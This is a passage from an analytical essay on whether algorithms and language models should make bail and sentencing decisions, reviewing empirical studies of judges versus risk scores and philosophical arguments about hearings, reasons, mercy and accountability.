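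The judges may also have had aims or information that the algorithm lacked. A report from the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data with a method developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method tests whether a judge's decisions are consistent with accurate predictions, allowing for the judge's own preferences and some extra information about the case. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes that these preferences and information can't explain, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is a minimum, so it doesn't show that the rest predict well. The estimate supports the view that some judges could learn from an algorithm, but it falls well short of showing that an algorithm should replace them all.

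### Judges who override a score

In *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024), Angelova and colleagues studied about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

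A lenient judge will see more missed court dates and new arrests than a strict one, even if both are equally good at spotting risk. To allow for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, for example, they compared that group with the 85% the algorithm rated safest. They also had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Using only best-case and worst-case guesses, they could place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. Because cases were assigned almost at random, they could narrow this to about 90%.

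On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by choosing which recommendations to override at random. But about 10% of the judges beat the algorithm and also made fairer decisions. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

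The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After they heard about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for the next defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points.

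This is strong evidence for automating bail in a court that works like this one. But the judges generally decided before the hearing, from a short report that included the score. The hearing usually lasted under five minutes, the judge typically asked the defendant nothing, and the prosecutor was almost never there. So the study shows that most of these judges were bad at using a short report to correct the score, and it can't show how well they would have done after a proper hearing. In Dane County, where commissioners could hear from lawyers, following the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners imposed.

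Many courts are so hurried that a defender of automation can say the realistic alternative to the algorithm is a judge with five minutes per case. Another option is to let only the better judges override the score. To do that fairly, a court would have to measure each judge's record over many cases, because it cannot tell from age or experience who is good at overriding the score.

### Why this does not carry over to sentencing

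Angelova and colleagues could score the judges because the law gave judges only one permissible aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. But the researchers point out that judges may pursue several aims at once in sentencing, and an algorithm often covers only some of them, as Virginia's risk score did.

Even a perfect forecast of reoffending does not show what an offender deserves. If an 80-year-old man kills his terminally ill wife at her request, two judges could both correctly predict whether he will reoffend and still disagree about whether to send him to prison for two years or let him go home.

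Ten years after sentencing, a court can find out whether an offender was arrested again, but nothing that happens in that time shows that the sentence should have been four years instead of six. Even the arrest record is hard to interpret, because the sentence may have changed the offender's behaviour. Prison prevents most new crimes while it lasts, but someone who leaves without a job may then be more likely to commit one.

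### Persuasion as the test

If we can't tell from outcomes whether a sentence was right, we could assess the reasons for it instead. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that we should accept a machine as a judge if its written opinions persuade experts as often as human judges' opinions do.

Volokh starts from the principle that only the output matters. If an opinion is sound, it makes no difference whether its author followed legal rules in some deep sense or generated a million drafts and threw most of them away. The machine needs to match only the average judge, because that is who it would replace. His proposed test is named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten ordinary judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote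 which. The program passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average judge does.

The program would decide a case by writing the best opinion it could for each possible result, estimating which was most persuasive, and adopting that one. Volokh applies this to discretionary choices too, including "what sentence is proper given the circumstances". The program's ability to find facts would require a separate test, using recorded testimony in cases where the organisers know the truth.

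The last step in Volokh's argument is to promote the AI from assistant to judge. A law firm checks a junior lawyer's drafts for years, then makes the lawyer a partner and mostly stops checking. If judges almost never need to correct an AI's draft opinions, and the AI passes the blind test, Volokh sees no good reason to keep it as an assistant. Promoting it would also remove the influence of human prejudices, such as sympathy for attractive litigants or for lawyers who gave money to the judge's election campaign.

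One worry is that a persuasive machine might manipulate its readers. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders. If they are really persuaded, they believe the result is correct, and it would be odd for them to call the machine a bad judge.

This reply works better for a legal question with two possible answers than for the length of a prison sentence. A skilled writer can make four years sound right for a robbery, and could probably do the same for six. Retired judges who read only one of these opinions may sincerely agree with it, whichever one it is. The program would pass either way, although the two sentences differ by two years. Having the program compare its own opinions does not solve this, because the sentence that is easiest to defend may not be the fairest. A long sentence may be easier to defend when the victim's injuries are vivid and the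 facts in the defendant's favour are dull.

An experiment could measure how serious this problem is. Half the panel would read the program's argument for a four-year sentence, and the other half would read its argument for six years. If both halves agreed with what they had read, the test would be measuring how well the program writes rather than how good its sentencing decisions are.

The promotion step also has a weakness. Judges may leave an AI's drafts unchanged because the drafts are good, or because the judges lack the time to correct them. Shanghai's acceptance rates were hard to interpret for a similar reason. Volokh's blind test guards against mistaking a lack of time for approval, but a court looking for savings might skip the test and cite how rarely its judges change the drafts.

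Volokh does not think courts should rush to adopt AI judges. The United States would first need constitutional changes, and he sees hacking and exploitable glitches as the main practical dangers. Businesses could agree to try AI in private arbitration long before any state imposed it on criminal defendants.

### Language models in the judge's place

Volokh wrote about a program that did not yet exist. Researchers have since given judges' work to language models, but they have mostly compared decisions rather than how persuasive the opinions are.

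In the war crimes experiment described earlier, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, while the 31 federal judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked. They call it "a formalist judge, not a human judge". Its formalism is an advantage for someone who wants the law applied regardless of who the defendant is. But the experiment did not test whether the model would also ignore lawful reasons for leniency, which would be a serious fault in sentencing.

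Given the failed prompts, a legislature might not have been able to make GPT-4o more merciful by writing an instruction. Newer models may be easier to steer, but a court would have to check this before relying on it.

Posner and Saran did not conclude that models should take over. In a summary of their work, Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, say that AI should support human judgment rather than replicate it. Posner has since said in a lecture that language models are unlikely to replace human judges anytime soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

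A more recent experiment on sentencing itself favours the models. Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. The judges and models sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried prompts with and without worked examples, and prompts that asked the model to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark, and every model came closer to it than the judges did. The researchers suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

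The result on consistency is relevant to policy, since one model could replace 123 judges. The result on accuracy is much weaker than it sounds. If five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years for the same crime, their average sentence is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 10 years differs from it by 2, so it counts as more accurate than the judges, even though it is two years too harsh every time by the standard of their average.

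Perry and colleagues argue that a model which does better on this benchmark is also closer to any plausible correct sentence, but this does not follow. If the right sentence is 5 years, the model in the example is off by 5 years, while the judges are off by 3.4 years on average. The argument would work if the model's sentence equaled the judges' average, because that average can't be further from the right sentence than the judges' sentences are on average. When the model's sentence differs from the judges' average, the direction of the difference matters.

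Two cases are also too few to show that a model can distinguish more serious robberies from less serious ones, because a program that had memorised two numbers could have produced the same result. A stronger test would use a hundred cases that differ in legally relevant ways, such as provocation or remorse, and check whether the model's sentences changed in line with the judges' average.

### Speed and cost

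Delay can itself be a punishment, because someone who waits in jail for a trial or a sentence loses time that a later decision can't give back. If a model can decide at once and a judge can't, every week of waiting for a judge counts in favour of the model. Volokh also expects AI judges to be much cheaper, which would make the courts more accessible to people who aren't rich.

This argument rests on the weak premise that defendants wait because judges take time to decide. The court that Angelova and colleagues studied was open 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and its hearings took less than five minutes, so replacing the judge would have saved each defendant very little time. A model could end a wait caused by a judge's full diary, but it wouldn't help someone who waits three months for sentencing because the defence needs a psychiatric report. A court should find out what its defendants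 are waiting for before it accepts this argument.

Pressure to save money can also make sentencing decisions worse. In England and Wales, the OASys risk score was originally one part of a wide-ranging report on the offender. The lawyer Elizabeth Tiarks told Freiberger that as time and money ran out, most reports became shorter, and the score now often appears with little context. A model brought in to speed up sentencing would have to work from these shorter reports.

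Delay harms people who are locked up, so speed is a better reason to automate release than detention. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, and judges overrode about 12% of those recommendations. Automatic release on the algorithm's advice would have freed about ten more of every hundred defendants, while a judge still heard the cases in which it recommended detention. Some of those ten would have missed court or committed a crime, and a few of the better judges had probably identified them correctly. But the policy would get most of the benefit of speed while leaving every decision to detain with a judge.

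The cases that are easiest to automate tend to be the ones where speed matters least. Freiberger mentions parking offences, where penalties are already nearly automatic and there is plenty of data. Few people would object to a machine issuing those fines, but faster decisions would bring little benefit because hardly anyone is held in jail while waiting for one.

### How good is good enough?

A court that accepted one of these arguments would still have to decide when a model was good enough to take over sentencing. Ryberg has asked what standard the court should use, and the obvious answers are poor.

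Accuracy is the natural standard for a risk score, but the better choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is, as the Dane County results showed. If a false alarm leads to an extra year in prison, how bad that error is depends partly on whether the year goes beyond what the offender deserved. So even the choice of a forecasting tool depends on a view about punishment.

Judging a model that sets sentences by how closely it matches human judges, the natural standard, would reward it for copying their prejudices, as noted earlier. A better standard is the sentence that the best theory of punishment would prescribe, but philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and most theories are too imprecise to determine whether a given burglary deserves six months or eight.

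Chiao thinks this is the wrong standard, and would compare AI with what courts do now instead of with an ideal that no court has reached. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement unless we know the ideal we are aiming for.

That reply sets a higher standard than we need. People who disagree about the right sentence for burglary can still agree that it should not double because of who the judge is, or rise because of the defendant's race. If a model removed those differences without changing the average sentence, nearly everyone could call it an improvement. They would disagree again if the average changed. A model could close a racial gap by giving everyone either the longer sentence or the shorter one, and a theory of equality alone is not enough to choose between them.

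The missing standard is also a problem for courts that want a model only for advice. If judges give six months after seeing a predicted sentence when they would otherwise have given eight, the court can measure the change, but it can't tell whether the advice helped unless it knows which sentence was better.

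## The case against automating any decision about liberty

The arguments for letting a model decide all depend on how well it performs, but some opponents think its performance is irrelevant. Leins and colleagues wrote that decisions about human freedom arguably need more consideration than an algorithm gives, but they did not say what the algorithm leaves out. Other writers have answered that question with arguments about hearings, reasons, blame, mercy and responsibility.

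These arguments differ in how much they would rule out. If an objection would disappear once models became accurate enough, it supports waiting for better models rather than a permanent ban. Courts that accepted an objection that applies even to models that only advise judges would have to give up the risk scores and sentencing software they already use.

### The right to be heard

Nobody should lose their liberty without a chance to influence the decision, and a model that reads a file and returns a number gives the defendant no such chance. The drug courier in the earlier example knew that her partner had threatened her, but this was not in the accusation, and the court will never find out if nobody asks her.

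In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) accepts that people often have information like this but doubts that it gives them a right to a human decision maker. If a model ignores facts that matter, Huq would rather add those facts to the model, which would also help people who would never have spoken up. Huq also argues that new facts make no difference when the law is a fixed rule. For example, a driver who broke a 50 mph limit gains nothing by explaining that the road was empty.

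Sentencing law is rarely that rigid. A judge who must impose a sentence no longer than necessary can consider almost anything the defendant says, and no developer can prepare an input for every story. But a language model could take the courier's statement, ask her questions and adjust her sentence accordingly. If it did this as well as a judge, she would lose none of the practical benefit of speaking.

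A model that works only from text could not yet assess honesty and regret well. In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024) point out that judges do this partly by watching people, which a transcript doesn't allow. They treat this as a technical problem that models able to process sound and images might overcome, and they note that judges also find these assessments hard.

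Some defenders of hearings believe that being heard has value even when it doesn't change the decision, because the court is treating the defendant as a person whose account matters. Huq replies that American law protects this interest less than it seems to. Most defendants speak through lawyers, and those who represent themselves must follow strict formal rules. A hurried hearing can also be humiliating, and some people might prefer an impersonal machine to a powerful stranger who dislikes them. This is plausible for the bail court where hearings lasted under five minutes and the judge typically asked nothing, but it is a better reason to improve such hearings than to abolish them.

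Showing a judge a prediction is compatible with the right to be heard, because the judge can still listen to the defendant. That right does rule out laws like Louisiana's parole bar, under which prisoners lose their hearing because of a score.

### The actual reasons for a sentence

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a ruling an exercise of judicial power, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). In his view, a court can bind people only if it can justify the decision in their particular case. A human judge must have written that justification and be able to defend it, and a higher court must be able to review it. He thinks statistical systems cannot meet these requirements, however accurate they are, because they produce correlations rather than reasons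 about the case.

The 2019 prison-term model predicted 18 months for Cui, the man who bit a police officer, but he could not learn from that prediction why he deserved 18 months rather than 12. It is less clear that a language model would fail to give him reasons, because it could write several pages about the quarrel, the bite and his behaviour afterwards. Valvoda and colleagues wrote in 2024 that legal models could not give reasons for their decisions, but courts in China now use AI to draft whole judgments.

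The written reasons may still not be the real ones. A model might add six months because the defendant's surname resembles those of people whom past courts punished harshly, then justify the increase with a persuasive paragraph about the victim's injuries. The defendant would appeal against that justification without knowing that the surname had affected the sentence.

Human judges can also give reasons that differ from their real ones, with or without knowing it. Judge Horne cited COMPAS when sentencing Loomis and later said it had made no difference. Huq argues that people can't inspect each other's brains any better than they can inspect a model, and that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. In his view, an algorithm has reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose its data and goal.

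The reasons behind a risk score's design are a poor substitute for a judge's reasons at sentencing. A company may have had a sensible reason to include age at first arrest, but that reason concerns prisoners in general. A prisoner can't learn from it what the court made of his remorse, and it gives him nothing to dispute about his own case.

Huq's comparison with human brains is a better objection. If neither judges nor models reliably reveal what caused their decisions, De Oliveira's case for a human author must rest on accountability, meaning the judge's ability to defend the reasons and take responsibility for them, rather than on honesty alone.

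De Oliveira would allow AI to support a decision as long as human reasoning still legally decides the case. The Rotterdam pilot, in which judges decided first and then revised a draft of their reasons, comes closer to this standard than the Jiangsu system that judges called "multiple-choice justice". But the argument also rules out some advice. Zilly's COMPAS score apparently added six months to his sentence, and the scoring method was secret, so no judge could have fully explained the extra six months to him.

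### Treatment as an individual

Group data can support a sound forecast about one person, but many people think the state should act against a person only for what that person has done. Huq traces this idea to Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea of human dignity to strike down a law that allowed hijacked planes to be shot down.

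The simple form of the objection also applies to human judges, since they too generalise from other cases. Huq finds a better version in the work of the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Only her belief depends on the screen's colour at that moment, so if the screen turns out to be red, something has gone wrong with her eyesight, while the owner has merely been unlucky.

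The difference between statistical and eyewitness evidence matters when a court assigns blame. If nine in ten people who leave a shop by the back door have stolen something, police who fine everyone who uses that door will be right 90% of the time. But a customer heading for that door will pay the same fine whether or not she steals, so the policy gives her no reason to be honest. If the police relied on a witness who watched what she did, she could avoid the fine by not stealing.

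Huq concludes that group evidence is acceptable for predictions, including those used in bail and parole decisions, but more troubling when a court assigns responsibility for past acts. Even then, Huq thinks the lost deterrence is a problem for the state and not a complaint the defendant can raise.

The defendant still has a complaint, because people can stay out of prison by obeying the law only if punishment depends on what they choose to do. At sentencing, the court has already established his guilt from evidence about him. If it then adds a year because 19-year-olds like him often reoffend, that year depends on his age, which he could not control, rather than on how he committed the offence.

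Making a model more accurate by adding more facts about groups would not answer this complaint. The complaint applies to a judge who reasons that "young men like you always come back", but not to a model that uses only the defendant's own conduct. It is therefore an objection to a kind of evidence rather than to machines. It also applies when a score only advises the judge, because a judge who adds a year because of a score has done what a machine using that score would do. Anyone who thinks courts may lengthen sentences to protect the public, as the law in many places allows, must reject at least part of the argument.

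Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on facts that are easy to quantify, and that this changes the nature of the decision. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, a risk score made people more sensitive to risk, which suggests that advice can also change the nature of a decision.

### Condemnation

A prison sentence for assault is supposed to condemn what the attacker did, which a parking fine need not do. Victorian law lists denunciation among the purposes of sentencing. On the expressive theory of punishment, the length of a sentence conveys how seriously the community blames the offender. Blame has to come from someone who understands the wrong and could be blamed in turn. A model that outputs "36 months" for a burglar doesn't blame him, so the sentence isn't punishment in the full sense, even if he is locked up.

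One difficulty for this argument is that judges condemn on behalf of the state, so a judge who privately thinks a drug law is foolish can still pass a valid sentence under it. Legislatures fix some sentences in advance, and a mandatory life sentence condemns a murderer even though the judge has no choice. Perhaps a model could convey the public's condemnation in the same way.

Legislators who vote for a mandatory life sentence for murder intend it for every murderer, but when a model sentences a burglar to 36 months, nobody has decided that he should serve that long. The legislature approved the model without considering his sentence, and the company that trained it had never heard of him. If a slightly different training run would have produced 30 months, the extra six months do not reflect anyone's judgment of what he did.

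This argument holds no matter how accurate the model becomes, but it applies only to punishment. Pretrial detention isn't supposed to condemn anyone, because the accused may be innocent. Huq, who rejects most arguments for a right to a human decision, accepts that machines may be unsuited to assigning blame. But he points out that governments mostly use machines to make predictions.

A judge can take an AI system's advice and still condemn the offender if the judge considers the suggested sentence and comes to believe that the offender deserves it. A judge who signs a drafted sentence after less than a minute probably hasn't done that.

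### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be people who could be judged themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. This should encourage humility, and it makes the verdict an act of self-government instead of something rulers do to their subjects. A machine can't go to prison, so it can't trade places with the defendant, and they say the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

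In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that their argument would give us a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines were better in every measurable way.

Critics can reply that the possibility of a judge and defendant trading places is mostly theoretical. A wealthy judge of 60 is very unlikely to stand trial for robbing a shop, and will never do so as a poor 19-year-old. The possibility seems valuable mainly because it makes judges careful and fair. If a machine were careful and fair without it, defendants might lose nothing that matters to them.

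Many people would object to a hereditary class of judges who were exempt from the criminal law, however good their decisions were, because the judges would not share the position of the citizens living under them. This suggests that role reversal matters for its own sake. But much of the resentment would be about privilege, and a machine gets no benefit from its exemption, so the argument is weaker against machines than against a privileged class.

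The people who run the machine may be a more suitable target. They are subject to the criminal law, but Valvoda and colleagues observe that they are much less exposed than trial judges to the particular decisions their tools produce. For example, an engineer who lengthens a thousand sentences by changing a setting may never see a defendant.

Role reversal doesn't forbid advice, since a judge who reads a prediction could still stand in the dock.

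### Law that has to change

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, court decisions can bind later courts. Valvoda and colleagues argue that judges there make law as well as apply it, and that this requires moral and political judgment about how society is changing. A model trained on old cases will tend to preserve old attitudes. If it had learned from courts that treated a husband's violence as a private matter, it would probably have kept recommending light sentences for violent husbands after the public changed its mind.

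Most sentences, however, such as eight months for a burglar, make no new law for other courts to follow. Valvoda and colleagues describe a proposal to automate the lower courts while human judges hear appeals and continue to develop the law. Their argument also has less force in civil-law countries such as China, where past decisions carry weight but do not bind courts, so it hardly applies to the model that started this dispute.

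Keeping humans in the appeal courts would help, but they would have fewer occasions to reconsider the usual sentence. A trial judge who departs from it and explains why gives an appeal court a reason to do so. If a model always gave the usual sentence, only the parties could challenge it, and some defendants would have no lawyer able to make that argument.

Valvoda and colleagues class moral judgment as a technical challenge that better models might meet, but they regard concentrated power and fragility as inherent challenges. When they wrote, England had 3,174 judicial posts, held by people who work separately and can check one another. If one model replaced most of them, whoever controlled it would control sentencing policy, and a single fault or cyberattack could affect every court. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* describes a similar threat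 to judicial independence and the separation of powers.

Even an accurate model would be dangerous, because a new government could alter it. Courts could spread control over sentencing by using several models from independent developers, but then a defendant's sentence might depend on which model handled the case. Automation's main advantage over human judges is consistency, which comes from the same centralisation that makes it dangerous.

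A tool that only advises judges can also centralise power. If every judge consults it, its owner has some influence over all of them, especially when ignoring its advice alerts their superiors, as it does in some Chinese courts.

### Mercy in cases nobody foresaw

Suppose a released prisoner breaks his curfew to drive a neighbour's child to hospital, and the rules say that anyone who breaks curfew goes back to prison. A sensible judge who understands what the rule is for would say it wasn't written for a case like this. Suppose another man breaks his curfew to go drinking and has no excuse, but his daughter is dying. He may deserve to go back to prison, but the judge may still show mercy and let him stay with her.

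A good enough model might recognize when a rule should not apply, since people can often explain why. Mercy is harder to automate. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, that role reversal makes it easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

A model could learn to release fathers with dying daughters if past judges had done so, and a father would get home just as early. Whether this counts as mercy is more than a dispute about words if mercy is valuable partly because another person chooses not to demand what justice allows. In that case, a model that copies the results leaves out part of that value, though the father might reasonably care more about getting home.

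Huq objects that nobody has a right to mercy, so the hope of it can't create a right to a human judge. But a defendant could have a claim to a decision maker who is able to show mercy without having a claim to receive it, just as a job applicant has no right to the job but may still have a right to have someone read the application.

Huq also notes that an official can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has decided. This is a better reply, because the person who shows mercy need not be the one who sets the sentence. A court could automate the first decision and let a judge reduce any sentence for any reason. But that power would do little for prisoners whose cases the judge never reviewed.

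Advice leaves room for mercy if the judge can easily depart from it. A rule that makes the judge defend every lenient sentence to the head of the court will probably make mercy rarer, even though it doesn't forbid it.

### Who answers for the sentence

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computers. Leins and colleagues summarise them in their reply to the 2019 paper. Suppose an automated system sentences a thief to 36 months when 24 would have been right, partly because nobody told the system that he had repaid the victim. Each barrier would make it harder to hold anyone accountable for the extra year.

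- **Many hands.** A prosecutor described the case, a company trained the model, past judges supplied the sentences it learned from, and officials bought it. Each contributed something, and none of them chose 36 months.
- **Bugs.** Everyone expects software to contain mistakes, so the company can treat this one as normal instead of as somebody's fault.
- **Blaming the computer.** Officials can tell the thief that the system made the decision, and many people will accept that as an answer.
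- **Developers who avoid responsibility.** The company wants to own the system and profit from it without being liable for what it does.

These barriers can be changed. A legislature could make the court system pay compensation for every wrongful month in prison, whoever made the mistake, and name an official who must answer for the model's performance. Someone would then have a reason to find the missing repayment. These measures would be easier to apply to a factual error than to a sentence that is too harsh, because nobody can prove what the right sentence was.

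The accountability argument also assumes that human judges are answerable now, but a federal ruling in Nevada on August 12, 2026 casts doubt on part of that assumption. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his divorce case. According to Yona in *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of his motions as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that AI had reviewed the motions and that Parlade had not checked the result.

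American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* (Berman, 2026) describes a suit against a judge, Parlade, in which Phillips argued that a ruling made entirely by AI was not a judicial act. The federal judge hearing the suit, Gloria Navarro, disagreed and dismissed it. She held that immunity applied even if AI had made the ruling, because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the dispute concerned a case before Parlade.

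Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman found nothing in the decision to support the claim. This was at least Phillips's tenth federal case over state court proceedings, and he had won none of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). The ruling doesn't permit judges to hand decisions to AI, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out.

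It does show that an American judge who let software decide a case would probably owe the losing party no damages. It is also in tension with De Oliveira's view that exercising judicial power requires human reasoning, because a ruling can count as a judicial act for the purposes of immunity even if no human reasoned about it.

Judges are answerable in other ways. They usually have to explain a sentence in public, a higher court can overturn it, and in some places voters can remove them. When a judge in Esquel, Argentina, used ChatGPT to draft part of a judgment, the appeal court annulled the conviction. A legislature could let defendants appeal against a machine's sentence in the same way. The legislature could not make the machine regret an unjust sentence or fear for its reputation, but it could dismiss the official who approved the machine.

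So the accountability argument depends more on institutions than on accuracy. A more accurate model would produce fewer wrongful decisions, but it wouldn't determine who should answer for the rest.

The argument also creates a problem for AI that only advises judges. Valvoda and colleagues compare legal AI with self-driving cars. Manufacturers usually deny responsibility when a car only assists the driver, and accept it when the car can fully drive itself in some conditions. Responsibility is least certain when the car drives but a person must be ready to take over. A judge who approves hundreds of machine-written drafts a year is in a similar position. Responsibility might be clearer if the judge did the work, or if the state admitted that the machine was doing it.

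### Whether people would accept a machine judge

Even a correct sentence may do some damage if the public thinks a machine should not have imposed it. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links obedience to the law with whether people feel that officials listened to them, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence. If defendants took a machine's sentence less seriously, automation could increase crime even if every sentence were correct.

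Lat reports in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that some research finds people regard human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference known as the human-AI fairness gap. Huq quotes a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues on automated decisions, in which some people thought the very idea of basing an important decision on past data was unfair.

A fairness gap alone does not show what people object to. They may assume that a machine makes more mistakes or won't listen, and both assumptions could become false. People also tend to forgive a person's error more readily than an algorithm's, so the gap would remain even if the machine made fewer errors. To find out, researchers could tell some participants that the AI judge held a full hearing and was as accurate as a human one. People would be objecting to the machine itself if the gap remained, and to bad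 procedures and expected mistakes if it disappeared.

Public resistance can make decisions worse. In 2018 residents of Flint, Michigan, pressured the city to stop using a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Flint shows that people may reject a machine even when it performs well. But the case for giving way to the public is stronger in a criminal court, because a defendant has an interest in who judges him.

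The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to calls for decisions by AI. Perceived unfairness is therefore a reason for caution while it lasts, but a poor basis for a permanent ban.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq examines most of these arguments and concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision. People choose an algorithm's design, data and goal, so every machine decision already involves humans. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to have someone review the case after the machine has dealt with it. Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which would also protect privacy, equality and fair procedure.

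A forecasting tool is well calibrated, in the statistical sense, if the events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Under Huq's right, a person could object to the state's use of a flawed system, but a single mistake would not by itself be a wrong. Huq compares this with criminal trials, where proof beyond reasonable doubt still leaves some risk of convicting an innocent person.

The case of Catherine Taylor, a woman from Arkansas, makes this hard to accept. She could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that we should count all the mistakes a system makes, including those that human reviewers add.

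Suppose a machine makes 1,000 detention decisions and wrongly detains 100 people. Of those who appeal, 40 were wrongly detained and 160 rightly. Reviewers decide correctly three times out of four, so they free 30 of the 40 but also mistakenly free 40 of the 160. Total errors rise from 100 to 110. If instead 80 of those who appealed had been wrongly detained and 120 rightly, the reviewers would correct 60 errors and add 30, and the total would fall to 70.

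Who appeals therefore matters a great deal, and Huq expects wealth to be a better predictor of that than the merits of the case. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades their children deserved.

But adding up the errors treats them all as equally bad. In the first version of the example, reviewers free 30 people who should never have been in jail and 40 who should have stayed there. If wrongly jailing someone is twice as bad as wrongly releasing someone, the appeals still do more good than harm. Criminal law usually treats needless imprisonment as the worse mistake, which is why a conviction requires so much proof.

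Huq's example from sentencing is the American federal guidelines. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply. By one estimate they doubled, and a defendant could get six months more for being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. This is good evidence that discretion can make sentences less equal. It doesn't show that the mandatory sentences were right, and Huq concedes that we can't call a disparity unjustified without some idea of why we punish.

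That concession limits the scope of the proposed right. A court can check a bail tool's forecasts against what released people do, but no later event can show that a sentence was correct, so a machine that sets sentences can be calibrated only against what other judges would have done. Huq also says machines should not make ethical or morally charged judgments, and deciding what an offender deserves is clearly such a judgment.

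For bail, Huq's right may protect more people than a right to a hurried human decision, because a good audit can find a fault that affects thousands of defendants, most of whom would never have known to complain. But there is little reason to choose only one protection. The state could audit the tool regularly and still let people like Taylor correct a false record, which is much easier than asking a reviewer to make a better forecast.

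### How far each argument reaches

Most of these arguments are about protecting people who could lose their liberty. They are weak objections to automatically releasing low-risk defendants before trial, because a released defendant has no sentence to contest and has received no blame. The claim that algorithms should stay out of every decision about liberty is therefore too broad. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a machine should not decide how long to imprison someone, and the answers below concern that use unless otherwise noted.

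| Argument | Does it hold however accurate the model becomes? | Does it also forbid mere advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be heard | Only if being heard by a person matters apart from the result | No, if the defendant can still change the judge's mind |
| Actual reasons | Yes, if a person must be able to defend them | Only advice that affects the sentence and that nobody can explain |
| Individual treatment | Yes, if the model relies on facts about groups | Yes, where a judge lengthens a sentence because of group risk |
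| Condemnation | Yes for punishment, but it does not apply to bail | No, if the judge really agrees with the sentence |
| Role reversal | Yes, though it has less force against a machine than against privileged human judges | No |
| Development of the law | No, though the danger of concentrated power remains | No, but widely shared advice also concentrates power |
| Mercy | Only if mercy must come from a person, who could also act after the machine | No, if the judge can easily depart from the advice |
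| Accountability | Yes, until the law makes someone answerable for the model | No, but advice can make it less clear who is responsible |
| Perceived unfairness | Only while the public continues to object | Not by itself |

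## What courts and lawmakers allow

Leins and colleagues thought algorithms should arguably play no part in decisions about human freedom. Few lawmakers have gone that far. Most official rules on AI in courts let it advise judges but not replace them. These rules differ mainly in which kinds of advice they restrict, and a few ban some kinds completely.

### Which court tools the EU treats as high-risk

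The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and lists others as high-risk. A high-risk use is lawful, but the system must meet requirements, including on accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list. The Commission took comments on the draft until July 23, 2026, so the final version may differ.

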